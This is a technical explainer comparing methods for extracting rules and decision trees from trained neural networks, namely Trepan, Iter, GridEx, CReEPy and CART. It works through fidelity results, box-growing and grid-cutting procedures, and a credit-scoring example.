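| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data on all four problems, and the differences were statistically significant except on promoters. They were also small, at least by the number of tests:

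| Problem | C4.5: tests (literals) | ID2-of-3: tests (literals) | Trepan: tests (literals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 (17.5) | 15.7 (48.8) | 11.8 (20.8) |
| Promoters | 11.2 (11.2) | 12.6 (47.5) | 9.2 (23.8) |
| Protein coding | 155.0 (155.0) | 66.0 (455.3) | 10.0 (36.0) |
| Voting | 20.1 (20.1) | 19.2 (77.3) | 11.2 (20.8) |

Craven and Shavlik conclude that Trepan's trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they judged this by size and did not ask anyone to read the trees. One tree in the thesis, for protein coding, has only two tests, but one requires at least 11 of 13 conditions and the other at least 14 of 28. Few people would find such a tree easy to interpret.

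The 1996 experiment also provides little evidence about mixed features, because only the heart-disease data contain continuous ones. The thesis repeats the four problems with larger samples and adds four others: syllable stress in English words, telephone-line faults, exchange rates and lift control.

| Problem | Discrete features | Continuous features | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 15 | 0 | 96.8% |
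| Heart disease | 8 | 5 | 96.0% |
| Protein coding | 64 | 0 | 94.1% |
| Word stress | 7 | 0 | 91.0% |
| Lift control | 12 | 19 | 89.4% to 91.9% |
| Telephone faults | 10 | 13 | 89.3% |
| Promoters | 57 | 0 | 89.1% |
| Exchange rates | 21 | 48 | About 80% |

Fidelity on mixed data ranges from among the best results to the worst, so mixing feature types doesn't seem to determine it. Even the heart-disease result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tree Craven prints as typical of the problem tests none of the five continuous features. The trees for lifts and exchange rates do contain thresholds on continuous features.

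On word stress, though, Trepan was significantly less accurate than an improved version of ID2-of-3 (83.9% against 85.3%). Craven attributes the gap largely to the limit of 31 tests, because Trepan's fidelity on this problem was still rising as the trees grew.

### Which parts of Trepan helped

Craven also removed parts of Trepan one at a time and measured fidelity again on the six classification problems, which don't include the exchange-rate and lift problems.

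On most problems, trees without m-of-n tests were less faithful to the network than trees with the same number of nodes that used them. The difference was greatest for promoters, where a tree with a single m-of-n test matched the network better than much larger trees with one feature per test. This comparison counts nodes, but one m-of-n test can contain as many literals as a whole ordinary tree. In the thesis's main experiment, Trepan's promoter trees averaged 105.5 literals, compared with 7.0 for C4.5. The networks gave substantial weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence, so any faithful description would have been long.

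Generating inputs that imitated the training data also helped. When Craven instead picked all values with equal probability, fidelity fell considerably for heart disease and word stress. It fell dramatically for telephone faults, because Trepan used its tests on regions where almost no real cases occur. Re-estimating the distributions further down the tree made almost no difference on any problem. Either the new estimates were no more accurate, or the extra accuracy didn't lead to better trees.

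Craven also tested Trepan without the generated inputs, so that it learned only from training examples labelled by the network. Fidelity dropped for heart disease, word stress and promoters, and hardly changed for voting and protein coding. For telephone faults it rose from 89.3% to more than 95%. Craven's explanation is that many features in the telephone data depend on one another, so choosing their values separately produced misleading cases. He suggests replacing the independent distributions with a model that represents dependencies, such as a Bayesian network.

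Choosing the most promising leaf first made little difference to fidelity compared with growing the tree one level at a time. The main benefit of this approach is finer control over the tree's size.

### A network with numerical outputs

Trepan's leaves contain classes, so it can't directly describe a network whose output is a number. Weigend and colleagues had trained such a network to predict how much the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark would change the next day, without rule extraction in mind. To apply Trepan to this network, Craven had it describe only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall.

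On 216 test days, the network predicted the direction correctly 61.6% of the time, Trepan's tree 60.6%, the improved ID2-of-3 59.3% and C4.5 52.8%. Assuming that each day would repeat the previous day's direction was also right 52.8% of the time. With so few days, none of these differences was significant at the 5% level. Trepan's tree had five tests and 14 literals, while C4.5's had 103 tests.

The tree agreed with the network on only about 80% of days, and adding more tests after the first barely raised that figure. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a tiny change turns "up" into "down". Craven argues that the tree captured the larger movements. In a simulation, trading on the tree's predictions produced gains and losses that closely followed those from the network's, which supports his argument.

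The lift network estimated the long-run values of stopping and of continuing, then chose the action with the higher value. It too disagreed with the tree mostly where the two values were almost equal. Craven suggests adding a third class, such as "either", so that the tree shows where the network's values for the two actions are close. A surrogate that has to reproduce the values themselves would need leaves that contain numbers or formulas, which he left to future work.

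### What later versions changed

Later researchers mostly changed the tests, the way Trepan generates inputs, or the kinds of output it can describe. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists several methods that replace m-of-n tests with ordinary ones, partly because m-of-n tests are awkward when there are many features. Craven had already written one version that tested a single feature at a time and another that allowed only "or" combinations. The survey also describes a method by Krishnan and colleagues that creates artificial examples with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates and keeps the best. The method then filters out unusual examples, and any tree learner can use the rest.

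In *X-TREPAN*, Karim and Zhou (2015) set out to extend Trepan to problems with numerical outputs, but their body-fat example still sorts people into classes (toned, healthy, flabby and obese). X-TREPAN was 96.8% accurate and the single-feature version of Trepan 92.1%, but the test covered 63 people, so the two differed by only three correct classifications. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity to the network.

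In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021), Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues modified Trepan to favour features linked to more general concepts when choosing a test, on the theory that people understand these more easily. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, uses an *ontology*, a formal description of how the concepts in a field relate to one another. In their loan example, "gender" is a kind of "quality", which is a kind of "entity".

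Unlike Craven, Confalonieri and colleagues tested how well people understood the trees. In an online study with trees from finance and medicine, they recorded participants' speed, accuracy and confidence on four kinds of task, along with how easy participants found the trees. The trees from Trepan Reloaded were significantly easier to understand than those from standard Trepan, with little loss of fidelity. But if two features separate the inputs almost equally well, Trepan Reloaded's preference for general concepts may lead it to select the one that the network uses less. The tree would then be easier to read but less accurate about which features the network relies on.

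## Why do Iter and GridEx need continuous features?

Iter and GridEx describe a network using boxes in the input space, which they build by moving sides and cutting ranges. Both operations require feature values that have an order and meaningful distances between them. Income values have both, but the categories rent, own and other have neither. Unlike Trepan, Iter and GridEx can describe a network whose output is a number, such as the credit score itself. Each box becomes a rule that predicts one constant for every input in the box.

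### How Iter grows its boxes

Iter starts with tiny boxes and enlarges them. Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *Achieving Complete Coverage with Hypercube-Based Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Techniques*, describe the starting boxes as little more than points. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Place one or more tiny boxes at random in the input space.
2. For each box, consider a thin strip along each of its sides, which means two strips per feature. The user sets the width of the strips.
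3. Average the network's outputs in each strip and compare the result with the average in the box. Where there are too few training examples, generate random inputs and query the network about them.
4. Across all the boxes, find the strip whose average is closest to that of its box, and add it to the box.
5. Return to step 2, unless the boxes fill the input space, no box can grow, or the number of rounds has reached a limit.
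6. Turn each box into a rule that predicts the average of the network's outputs there.

Boxes must not overlap, because an input in two boxes would have two predictions. Iter therefore can't add a strip that overlaps another box.

Suppose a network receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs their sum, *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. The input space is a square with sides of length 1. If a box covers *x*₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and *x*₂ from 0.4 to 0.5, its average output is 0.95. With strips 0.1 wide, Iter compares four options:

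| Strip | Average output in the strip | Difference from the box |
|---|---|---|
| Left (*x*₁ from 0.3 to 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Right (*x*₁ from 0.6 to 0.7) | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Below (*x*₂ from 0.3 to 0.4) | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Above (*x*₂ from 0.5 to 0.6) | 1.05 | 0.10 |

The strips above and below are equally good, so Iter adds one of them. For this network, the difference is larger at the ends of a longer side, so Iter lengthens the shorter side first and the box stays roughly square. The user sets the largest acceptable difference. If it is 0.2, the box stops growing at 0.4 by 0.4, because any further strip would differ by 0.25. The box's constant is off from the network's output by about 0.13 on average, and other boxes must cover the remaining 84% of the square.

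Boxes can also block one another. In the GridEx paper, Sabbatini and colleagues reproduce an example from Huysmans and colleagues in which the boxes leave a gap in the middle that none of them can fill. Four boxes arranged like the blades of a pinwheel have this effect:

| Box | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| D | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 |

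Together the four boxes cover 96% of the square, but not the centre, where both features lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Box A would have to grow upwards to reach it, but a strip along its whole upper side would overlap D. Each of the other three boxes would also overlap a neighbour if it grew towards the centre.

Huysmans and colleagues suggested filling such gaps with extra small boxes or making the strips thinner. According to Sabbatini and colleagues, the extra boxes work well on simple data, but on complicated data they become smaller and smaller and their number grows rapidly. Thinner strips require more rounds, so Iter is more likely to reach its limit before the boxes cover the space. Progress is slow even with thicker strips, since each round adds one strip to one box. With 20 boxes and ten features, Iter chooses from up to 400 strips in each round.

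### How GridEx cuts the input space

GridEx works in the opposite direction. It starts with the smallest box that contains all the training data and cuts it into cells:

1. Cut the range of every feature into equal parts. The user chooses how many.
2. Discard every cell that contains no training examples.
3. In each remaining cell, add some random inputs, query the network, and calculate the standard deviation of its outputs, which measures how widely they vary.
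4. Keep the cells whose standard deviation is within a threshold set by the user.
5. Merge neighbouring cells among those kept, beginning with the pair that has the lowest combined standard deviation. Stop when any further merger would exceed the threshold.
6. Return to step 1 for each cell that exceeded the threshold in step 4, unless the number of rounds has reached its limit.
7. Turn each cell into a rule that predicts the average of the network's outputs there.

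The GridEx paper illustrates this with two features and a standard deviation threshold of 2.0. The first round halves each feature's range, which produces four cells. Two are empty, and GridEx keeps the third because its standard deviation is 1.5. The fourth has a standard deviation of 2.1, so the second round splits it into nine. Five of these are empty and three are within the threshold. The third round splits the remaining one into four, only one of which contains data. Ignoring mergers, the result is five rules.

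For the network *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, suppose the training data are spread evenly over the square. A single rule would predict 1 everywhere and be off by 1/3 on average. Halving each side gives four cells with these average outputs:

| | *x*₁ from 0 to 0.5 | *x*₁ from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| *x*₂ from 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Four rules with these constants are off by 1/6 on average. Whether GridEx keeps all four depends on the threshold:

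| Threshold | Result | Standard deviation in each cell | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | GridEx merges everything into one rule | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | GridEx merges the cells into two halves | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | GridEx keeps the four cells | 0.20 | 0.17 |

With a threshold of 0.15, GridEx would cut all four cells again.

GridEx can only merge cells that share a whole side, even when this makes the rules less accurate. Merged cells must form a box so that one interval per feature can describe them. The two cells with an average of 1 touch only at a corner, so GridEx can't merge them, although their outputs vary in exactly the same way and one rule for both would be as accurate as two.

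Sabbatini and Calegari (2022), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors*, introduced GridREx, which replaces the constants with linear formulas. It fits a formula to the network's outputs in each cell and compares the formula's mean absolute error with the threshold. In this example, it finds *x*₁ + *x*₂ in all four cells and merges them, leaving one rule with no error. One rule is enough here because the network is itself a linear formula. When a network's output curves, GridREx also needs several cells. Readers also have to do some arithmetic to use each rule.

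By default, GridEx cuts all features into the same number of parts, even those that hardly affect the output. In its adaptive mode, the number depends on each feature's importance, scaled so that the most important feature scores 1. Sabbatini and colleagues suggest, as one option, leaving features below 0.1 uncut, halving those up to 0.65 and cutting the rest into three. They estimate importance with a standard routine based on linear regression, which can give too low a score to a feature if the output first rises and then falls as that feature increases.

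Sabbatini and colleagues advise using only one or two rounds, with two or three parts per feature. Halving a feature twice is better than cutting it into quarters at once, because the second round splits only the cells that are not yet within the threshold. Finding good settings can still take a lot of trial and error, so Sabbatini and Calegari added an automatic search for GridREx, called PEDRO. It compares runs that differ in one setting and accepts more rules only if the error falls enough to justify them.

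### Which steps need an order or a distance?

Trepan needs an order for its threshold tests but makes little use of distances. For Iter and GridEx, both matter at almost every step:

| Operation | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest and largest values in the data | Both | Order |
| Extend a side by a fixed width | Iter | Order and distance |
| Cut a range into equal parts | GridEx | Order and distance |
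| Decide which boxes are neighbours | Both | Order |
| Generate random inputs inside a box | Both | Meaningful values between the two ends |

None of these operations makes sense for the categories rent, own and other. A box that contains tenants has no direction to grow in, because neither of the other categories comes next. The categories also have no length to divide into equal parts and no smallest or largest value, and no two of them are closer to each other than any other two.

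The programs would run if someone wrote "rent", "own" and "other" as 1, 2 and 3. In their paper on coverage, Sabbatini and Calegari define a feature's possible values as a subset of the real numbers, so 1, 2 and 3 qualify. But the rules would then depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Halving the range from 1 to 3 puts the cut at 2, the value for "own". Cutting it into three gives each category its own cell, but "own" lies between "rent" and "other", so GridEx couldn't merge those two cells even though the credit network treats them identically. If the lender had numbered the categories in the order "own", "rent", "other", those two cells would be adjacent.

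The random inputs also cause a problem, because GridEx might query the network about an applicant whose housing is coded as 1.4, and the answer would reveal nothing about real applicants. One-hot coding avoids the false order, but the random inputs could still describe impossible applicants.

These operations rely on an assumption that Sabbatini and Calegari state for GridREx: nearby inputs should have similar outputs, or at least outputs that follow the same formula. GridREx also multiplies each feature by a number, which is possible for income but not for "rent". Sabbatini and Calegari conclude that GridREx is unsuitable for problems in which categorical features matter.

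Ordinal features are less clear-cut. A modified Iter could extend a box by one level of schooling at a time. A modified GridEx could divide the applicants into groups of roughly equal size instead of dividing the range into parts of equal length. These versions would need ordered values but not distances between them, so they still couldn't handle housing, whose values have no order.

Another option is to run GridEx separately for each combination of housing and employment, so that each box is just a range of incomes. This takes six runs for the credit network, but each additional categorical feature multiplies the number of runs by its number of categories.

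*Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Martens, Huysmans and colleagues, 2008) covers Re-RX, which also treats discrete and continuous features separately. It divides the inputs by their discrete features as far as possible and uses the continuous ones only in the last step, in a linear formula. The resulting rules can be hard to understand. In one credit-scoring example, the final step compares savings + 1.11 × income − 38,249.74 × insurance − 0.46 × debt with a cutoff that differs from group to group.

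### Do they also need numerical outputs?

The need for continuous features doesn't depend on the kind of output. Sabbatini and colleagues describe Iter and GridEx as methods designed for regression. But in 2008 Martens and colleagues, who included all three inventors of Iter, listed it as suitable for both classification and regression. They also listed Minerva, a newer method, as suitable for both. Minerva combines growing boxes with *sequential covering*, which means learning one rule, removing the examples it covers, and repeating with the rest.

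In their unified model of hypercube methods, Sabbatini and colleagues divide the work into three steps: partition the input space into boxes, approximate the network's output in each, and write the rules. They distinguish *input closeness*, which means that two boxes lie near each other, from *output closeness*, which means that the network behaves similarly in both. The two cells with an average of 1 in the earlier example are close in output, but they are not neighbours. Only output closeness depends on what the network predicts:

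| Type of prediction | Two boxes are close in output if |
|---|---|
| Class | The most common class is the same in both |
| Constant | Their average outputs differ by less than a threshold |
| Linear formula | One formula for both has an error no larger than the average error of two separate formulas |

The method also works when the outputs are classes. If we take only the employed owners in the credit network and cut their incomes into five equal ranges, the network refuses everyone in the two lowest ranges and approves everyone in the other three. Merging ranges leaves two rules: refuse below 40 and approve from 40 upwards. But the method can merge the range from 60 to 80 with the range from 80 to 100 only because incomes have an order.

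The criterion for classes is fairly crude because it compares only the most common answer in each box. If the network approves 51% of applicants in one box and 99% in the next, the two boxes count as close, and a rule that merged them would hide the difference.

In *Towards a unified model for symbolic knowledge extraction with hypercube-based methods* (2023), Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues applied the generalised methods to real classification problems, but they still describe Iter and GridEx as assuming continuous features. In the 2021 paper, Sabbatini and colleagues had named categorical features as one of the limitations they planned to address.

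### How GridEx compared with Iter

Sabbatini and colleagues tested both methods on one artificial data set and five real ones, using networks with one or two hidden layers. They also trained CART trees on the same data as a benchmark. The table shows how many rules each method produced and, for Iter, how many of those rules covered at least one training example.

| Data set | Features | Iter: all rules | Iter: rules with training data | GridEx | CART |
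|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Power plant | 4 | 329 | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Aerofoil noise | 5 | 113 | 64 | 38 | 50 |
| Energy efficiency | 8 | 55 | 25 | 13 | 40 |
| Gas turbine emissions | 10 | 44 | 14 | 41 | 50 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 23 | 11 | 12 | 15 |

The next table shows the mean absolute difference between the rules' predictions and the network's on test data. The units vary between data sets, so only values in the same row can be compared.

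| Data set | Iter | GridEx | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Power plant | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.44 |
| Aerofoil noise | 3.40 | 2.57 | 2.08 |
| Energy efficiency | 2.37 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Gas turbine emissions | 7.88 | 5.51 | 3.53 |
| Wine quality | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

GridEx matched the network more closely than Iter on every data set. On wine quality, GridEx had an R² of 0.46 against the network, while Iter had −0.12. A negative R² is worse than always guessing the network's average prediction. The network itself predicted the real wine ratings poorly, with an R² of 0.31.

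The evidence that GridEx needs fewer rules is weaker. In Sabbatini and colleagues' results, GridEx had fewer rules than Iter on two data sets, the same number on one and more on three, if Iter's irrelevant boxes are left out. They nevertheless write that GridEx produced as few rules as Iter or fewer in almost all cases, even by this count. On the gas turbine data, GridEx used 41 rules against Iter's 14, so the extra rules may partly explain its smaller error. GridEx's clearest advantage was on the aerofoil noise and energy efficiency data, where it had both fewer rules and smaller errors.

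Iter's settings may also have put it at a disadvantage. Sabbatini and colleagues started it with a single box, made its strips twice as wide as its inventors' default, and stopped it after 600 rounds, a limit it reached on four of the six data sets. They kept these settings for every data set and adjusted only the threshold, whereas for GridEx they also adjusted the number of cuts.

CART's trees were closer to the network than GridEx's rules on all five real data sets. The reason may be that CART chooses where to cut each feature, whereas GridEx cuts it into equal parts. Sabbatini and colleagues instead attribute the difference to CART's larger number of rules and to the constants in GridEx's rules. That seems less likely, because CART's leaves also contain constants, and on the power plant data CART had fewer rules as well as a smaller error.

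### Inputs that no rule covers

On the energy-efficiency data, GridEx's boxes filled 9.7% of the input space and contained every test example. Iter's boxes filled 83.5% but missed 3.3% of the test examples. GridEx did better because it discards cells without training data, whereas Iter spends much of its time on them. On the power plant data, more than 95% of Iter's boxes were empty.

Discarding empty cells keeps the list of rules short, but the rules then don't describe how the network behaves in those cells. GridEx could query the network there, as it does elsewhere, but it doesn't. The missing description matters to someone who wants to know how the network would treat an unusual applicant.

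In their paper on coverage, Sabbatini and Calegari propose assigning each uncovered input to the nearest box and using that box's prediction. They compare straight-line distances to the box's centre, to the average position of the data inside it, to its corners, and to points along its edges. A simpler alternative is to predict the average output for the whole data set.

Measuring to the centre takes little computation but favours small boxes. Suppose one box covers incomes from 0 to 60 and another covers incomes from 70 to 80, so their centres are 30 and 75. An applicant with an income of 61 is only 1 away from the larger box but would get the smaller box's prediction, because its centre is closer. Whichever points we measure to, the prediction for an uncovered input is a guess based on the network's behaviour elsewhere. The prediction also depends on the units of each feature, because straight-line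 distance combines the differences in all the features.

### Choosing better boxes

Sabbatini and Calegari regard equal cuts as the main weakness that GridEx and GridREx share, because the network's behaviour may change at other points. For an employed owner, the credit network's decision changes at an income of 40. If GridEx halves the range from 0 to 100, the cut falls at 50, and its rules are wrong about the 10% of employed owners with incomes between 40 and 50. A second round adds cuts at 25 and 75, but the rules are still wrong about the same people. A third reduces the error to 2.5%, but no number of halvings puts a cut at exactly 40. Dividing the range into five equal parts would, but the user would have to know in advance to choose five.

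Outliers can make the problem worse. If the scale had no upper limit and one applicant had an income of 1,000, the first cut would fall at 500 and leave everybody else in the same half. Adaptive mode doesn't solve this, because it changes only the number of parts, which are still equal in length.

Sabbatini and Calegari's alternative, CReEPy, draws boxes around clusters of data:

1. Replace the recorded outputs with the network's.
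2. Look for clusters among the examples, using a model that treats the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds.
3. Remove outliers and draw a box around a cluster. This divides the region into the box and everything outside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each part where the error exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum depth.
5. Write one rule for each final part, starting with the innermost box.

The user can choose between two clustering programs, ExACT and CREAM. CREAM compares the possible divisions at each stage and takes the one with the smallest error. The rules can predict a class, a constant or a linear formula.

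Nested boxes can shorten a description considerably. Suppose a network outputs 10 when both of its features are between 0.3 and 0.6, and 0 everywhere else. With separate boxes, describing it exactly takes five rules, one for the middle and four for the area around it. CReEPy could express the same thing in two:

if *x*₁ is from 0.3 to 0.6 and *x*₂ is from 0.3 to 0.6, predict 10; otherwise, predict 0.

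If the last rule is an "otherwise", every input has a prediction. But the order of the rules then matters, because a later rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do. A reader therefore can't understand a later rule on its own.

CReEPy normally includes a condition on every feature in every rule, which becomes tedious when there are many features. The user can have it leave out the less important features. CReEPy omits them only when it writes the rules, after clustering, so a shortened rule can apply to inputs outside the box it came from.

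Methods that turn clusters into boxes are older than CReEPy. Martens and colleagues describe one from 2002 for support vector machines. These are classifiers whose boundary between two classes depends on a small set of training examples called support vectors. The method stretches a box from the centre of a cluster to the farthest support vector. It then checks whether the classifier puts all the corners in the same class and, if not, tries again with more clusters. The boxes can overlap or leave gaps, so some inputs may get conflicting predictions and others none.

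CReEPy also requires continuous features, since its clusters group points that lie close together. Other clustering methods use measures of similarity that work for categories. *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019) describes a method that draws boxes around the data points that a model classifies as normal. Its clustering step has to account for whether the features are numerical, categorical or mixed, so the choice of clustering method can determine which features a box-based extractor accepts.

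*Hierarchical Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2025) introduced another successor, HEx, for both classifiers and regressors. HEx arranges the extracted knowledge in a hierarchy that covers every input, and avoids the jumps in the output that constants cause. In the paper's experiments, it did better than competing methods on predictive performance, coverage and readability.

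## Why can CART take almost any table of features?

CART accepts almost any table because it needs only a way to split the data into two groups and a way to score the split. The score depends on the network's outputs, so the kind of feature matters only when CART lists the possible splits. CART doesn't have to measure widths or find neighbours in the input space, as Iter and GridEx do.

CART stands for *Classification and Regression Trees*, the title of a 1984 book by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. CART would learn which applicants repay if the lender trained it on repayment records. To extract rules from the credit network, the lender trains CART on the network's decisions instead, so it learns which applicants the network approves. PSyKE, a software library for rule extraction, includes CART for both classifiers and regressors.

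### How CART grows a tree

For extraction, the procedure is:

1. Replace the recorded outputs with the network's.
2. List every way to divide the data in two using a single feature.
3. Score each division and keep the best one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each group, until the groups are too small or no division improves the score.
5. Prune the tree, which means cutting back branches that add little.
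6. Turn each path from the top of the tree to a leaf into a rule.

The score measures *impurity*, which is how mixed the outputs in a group are. For classes, the usual measure is the Gini impurity

$$H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group in class *k*. It is 0 when the whole group has the same class. Therneau and Atkinson (2023), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, interpret it as a probability of error: pick a member of the group at random, guess its class at random in the group's own proportions, and *H* is the chance that the guess is wrong. For numerical outputs, CART normally uses the mean squared distance from the group's average $\bar{y}$:

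$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2$$

A division of *n* examples into a left group and a right group then has the score

$$G = \frac{n_L}{n}H_L + \frac{n_R}{n}H_R$$

and CART picks the division with the lowest *G*. A leaf predicts the most common class or the average output in its group.

The credit network approves 40% of applicants, so the Gini impurity starts at 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. These are some of the possible first divisions:

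| Division | Impurity afterwards |
|---|---|
| Income below 60 / at least 60 | 0.18 |
| Income below 40 / at least 40 | 0.27 |
| Income below 80 / at least 80 | 0.30 |
| Own / rent or other | 0.46 |
| Employed / not employed | 0.46 |
| Rent / own or other | 0.47 |
| Other / own or rent | 0.47 |

CART therefore splits first at an income of 60. That single test gives the crude rule with 90% fidelity, and no second test reduces the number of disagreements with the network. Below 60, for example, the network refuses most owners and most non-owners, so a tree that separates them still predicts "refuse" for both. An algorithm that counted errors would stop after the first test. Therneau and Atkinson give this kind of case as a reason to use impurity instead. Separating owners from non-owners lowers impurity because the few approvals are all among owners, so CART continues and eventually copies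 the network exactly.

The first test also depends on which output CART has to imitate. If the network returned its score instead of a decision, the best first cut would be at an income of 50, the middle of the range, because the score rises steadily with income and does not jump at 60. Each leaf predicts a constant, so the tree can only approximate this rise with a series of steps.

### Listing the possible divisions

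| Kind of feature | Possible divisions | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | One value / the other | 1 |
| Ordinal, *k* values | A cut between two neighbouring values | *k* − 1 |
| Continuous, *n* different values in the data | A cut midway between two neighbouring values | *n* − 1 |
| Categorical, *k* values | Any grouping of the values into two sets | 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 |

Like Trepan, CART needs the order of incomes but hardly uses the distances between them. If income were measured in another currency, the same applicants would go down the same branches. This suits ordinal features, and Therneau and Atkinson note that the method seems to work especially well when their values have a clear order but uneven spacing.

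Categories don't need an order. Housing has three values, so there are 2² − 1 = 3 ways to divide them into two groups, which are the three housing rows in the table of first divisions. But the number of groupings roughly doubles with each extra category. *Splitting on categorical predictors in random forests* gives the example of a feature for which of 28 EU countries someone comes from, which has about 134 million groupings.

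A theorem reduces the number of groupings CART has to consider to 27. If the output is a number, CART can sort the *k* categories by their average output and consider only the *k* − 1 cuts in that sorted list. One of these cuts is always as good as the best of all the groupings.

The best grouping is a single cut in the sorted list because a category contributes less squared error in the group whose average output is closer to its own. If a category is in the wrong group, moving it reduces the error, and recalculating the two group averages can only reduce it further. The best grouping therefore puts every category whose average is below the midpoint between the two group averages in one group, and every category above it in the other.

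The theorem also holds for two classes. With "refuse" coded as 0 and "approve" as 1, the mean squared error in a group is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of approvals, which is half the Gini impurity. The credit network approves 30% of tenants, 30% of people in the third class and 50% of owners. Sorting the categories by these shares leaves two cuts to consider, and the better one separates the owners from everyone else. With three or more classes, a category has several shares instead of one average, so there is no single order. *Splitting on categorical predictors in random forests* offers only an approximate ordering for that case.

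The order has to come from the outputs. The same paper illustrates this with four digits that a tree must separate into odd and even. None of the three possible cuts in numerical order separates them, but sorting the digits by outcome puts the even ones next to each other, so one cut is enough.

### What current software accepts

CART can split on categorical features, but not every program that implements it does. Therneau and Atkinson's program, rpart, does this by dividing the categories into groups. One of their trees uses data on 146 patients to predict whether prostate cancer will progress. It splits on age, tumour grade (an ordinal feature) and the percentage of cells in a growth phase (a continuous one). It also splits on DNA pattern, a categorical feature, by separating two types from a third.

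The Python library scikit-learn has long accepted only numbers. Its version of CART still doesn't support categorical features in the stable release, according to the user guide, *Decision Trees*. scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), the list of changes in the version under development in November 2026, includes support for features with up to 256 categories. This support covers two-class problems and single numerical outputs, the same cases as the theorem, but excludes trees that minimise absolute error, which use medians instead of averages. XGBoost, a program that combines many trees, has offered similar splits since version 1.6, according to its *Categorical Data*.

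Until the new version is out, scikit-learn users have to convert the housing feature to numbers themselves. With one-hot coding, each column allows a test of one category against the rest. For three categories, these tests cover every way to split the categories into two groups. For four categories, they cover only four of the seven ways, so the tree may need several tests to express a grouping such as "own or rent".

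### Why the credit network needs eight leaves

Suppose a tree asks first whether the applicant owns a home, then whether they are employed, and then about income:

| Owns a home | Employed | Refuse if income is | Approve if income is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Below 40 | At least 40 |
| Yes | No | Below 60 | At least 60 |
| No | Yes | Below 60 | At least 60 |
| No | No | Below 80 | At least 80 |

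This tree copies the network exactly and has eight leaves, two per row. Each leaf gives a rule, such as:

if the applicant does not own a home, is employed and has an income of at least 60, approve.

The condition about not owning a home is unnecessary, because the network would approve an employed owner with that income too. It appears in the rule only because the path goes through that test. A reader could easily think that not owning a home counts in the applicant's favour.

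CART would start with income, but it also ends up with eight leaves. No tree that tests one feature at a time can match the network exactly with fewer. Four applicants only just qualify: an employed owner with an income of 40, an unemployed owner with 60, an employed tenant with 60 and an unemployed tenant with 80. If the first two shared a leaf, an unemployed owner with an income of 40 would reach it too, and the network refuses that person. The same problem arises for every other pair, so the four need separate leaves. Four applicants who only just miss out need four more leaves for the same reason.

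The difficulty is that the network adds up evidence, whereas a tree has no running total. It has to repeat its questions about income in every branch, with a different cutoff each time. For a network that approves when at least *m* of *n* independent yes-or-no features are true, the smallest exact tree has

$$\binom{n+1}{m}$$

leaves. "At least 5 of 10" takes 462 leaves and "at least 10 of 20" takes 352,716, although each is a single m-of-n rule.

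Sums are also hard for CART to learn from data. *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (2021) derives lower bounds on the errors trees make when the true relationship is a sum of separate effects. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) proves that, with enough data, CART does about as well as the best sum. But the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples, so halving it could take a million examples instead of a thousand. Methods designed for sums need only roughly four times as many examples to halve theirs. The paper leaves open whether CART learns faster than its guarantee.

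### Pruning

CART first grows a tree that is probably too large, then looks for the smaller version *T* that minimises

$$R(T) + \alpha|T|$$

where *R*(*T*) is the tree's error, |*T*| is its number of leaves and α is the price of a leaf. This is the trade-off between closeness and simplicity that every surrogate faces. With labels from a network, *R*(*T*) is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network disagree.

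For the credit network, the full tree makes no errors, so its error plus a penalty of α per leaf is 8α. The tree with the single test "income at least 60" has a total of 0.1 + 2α. The full tree has the lower total as long as α is below about 0.017. Above that, pruning leaves only the single test, and above 0.3 it leaves only one leaf, which refuses everyone. Another tree has five leaves and 95% fidelity, but no value of α makes its total lower than both of the others, so a reader who wanted a compromise between two leaves and eight would have to choose it by hand.

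Users normally set α by *cross-validation*. They divide the data into parts, test on each part once using trees grown on the rest, and choose the α with the lowest average error. Therneau and Atkinson also describe a more cautious version, which chooses the simplest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

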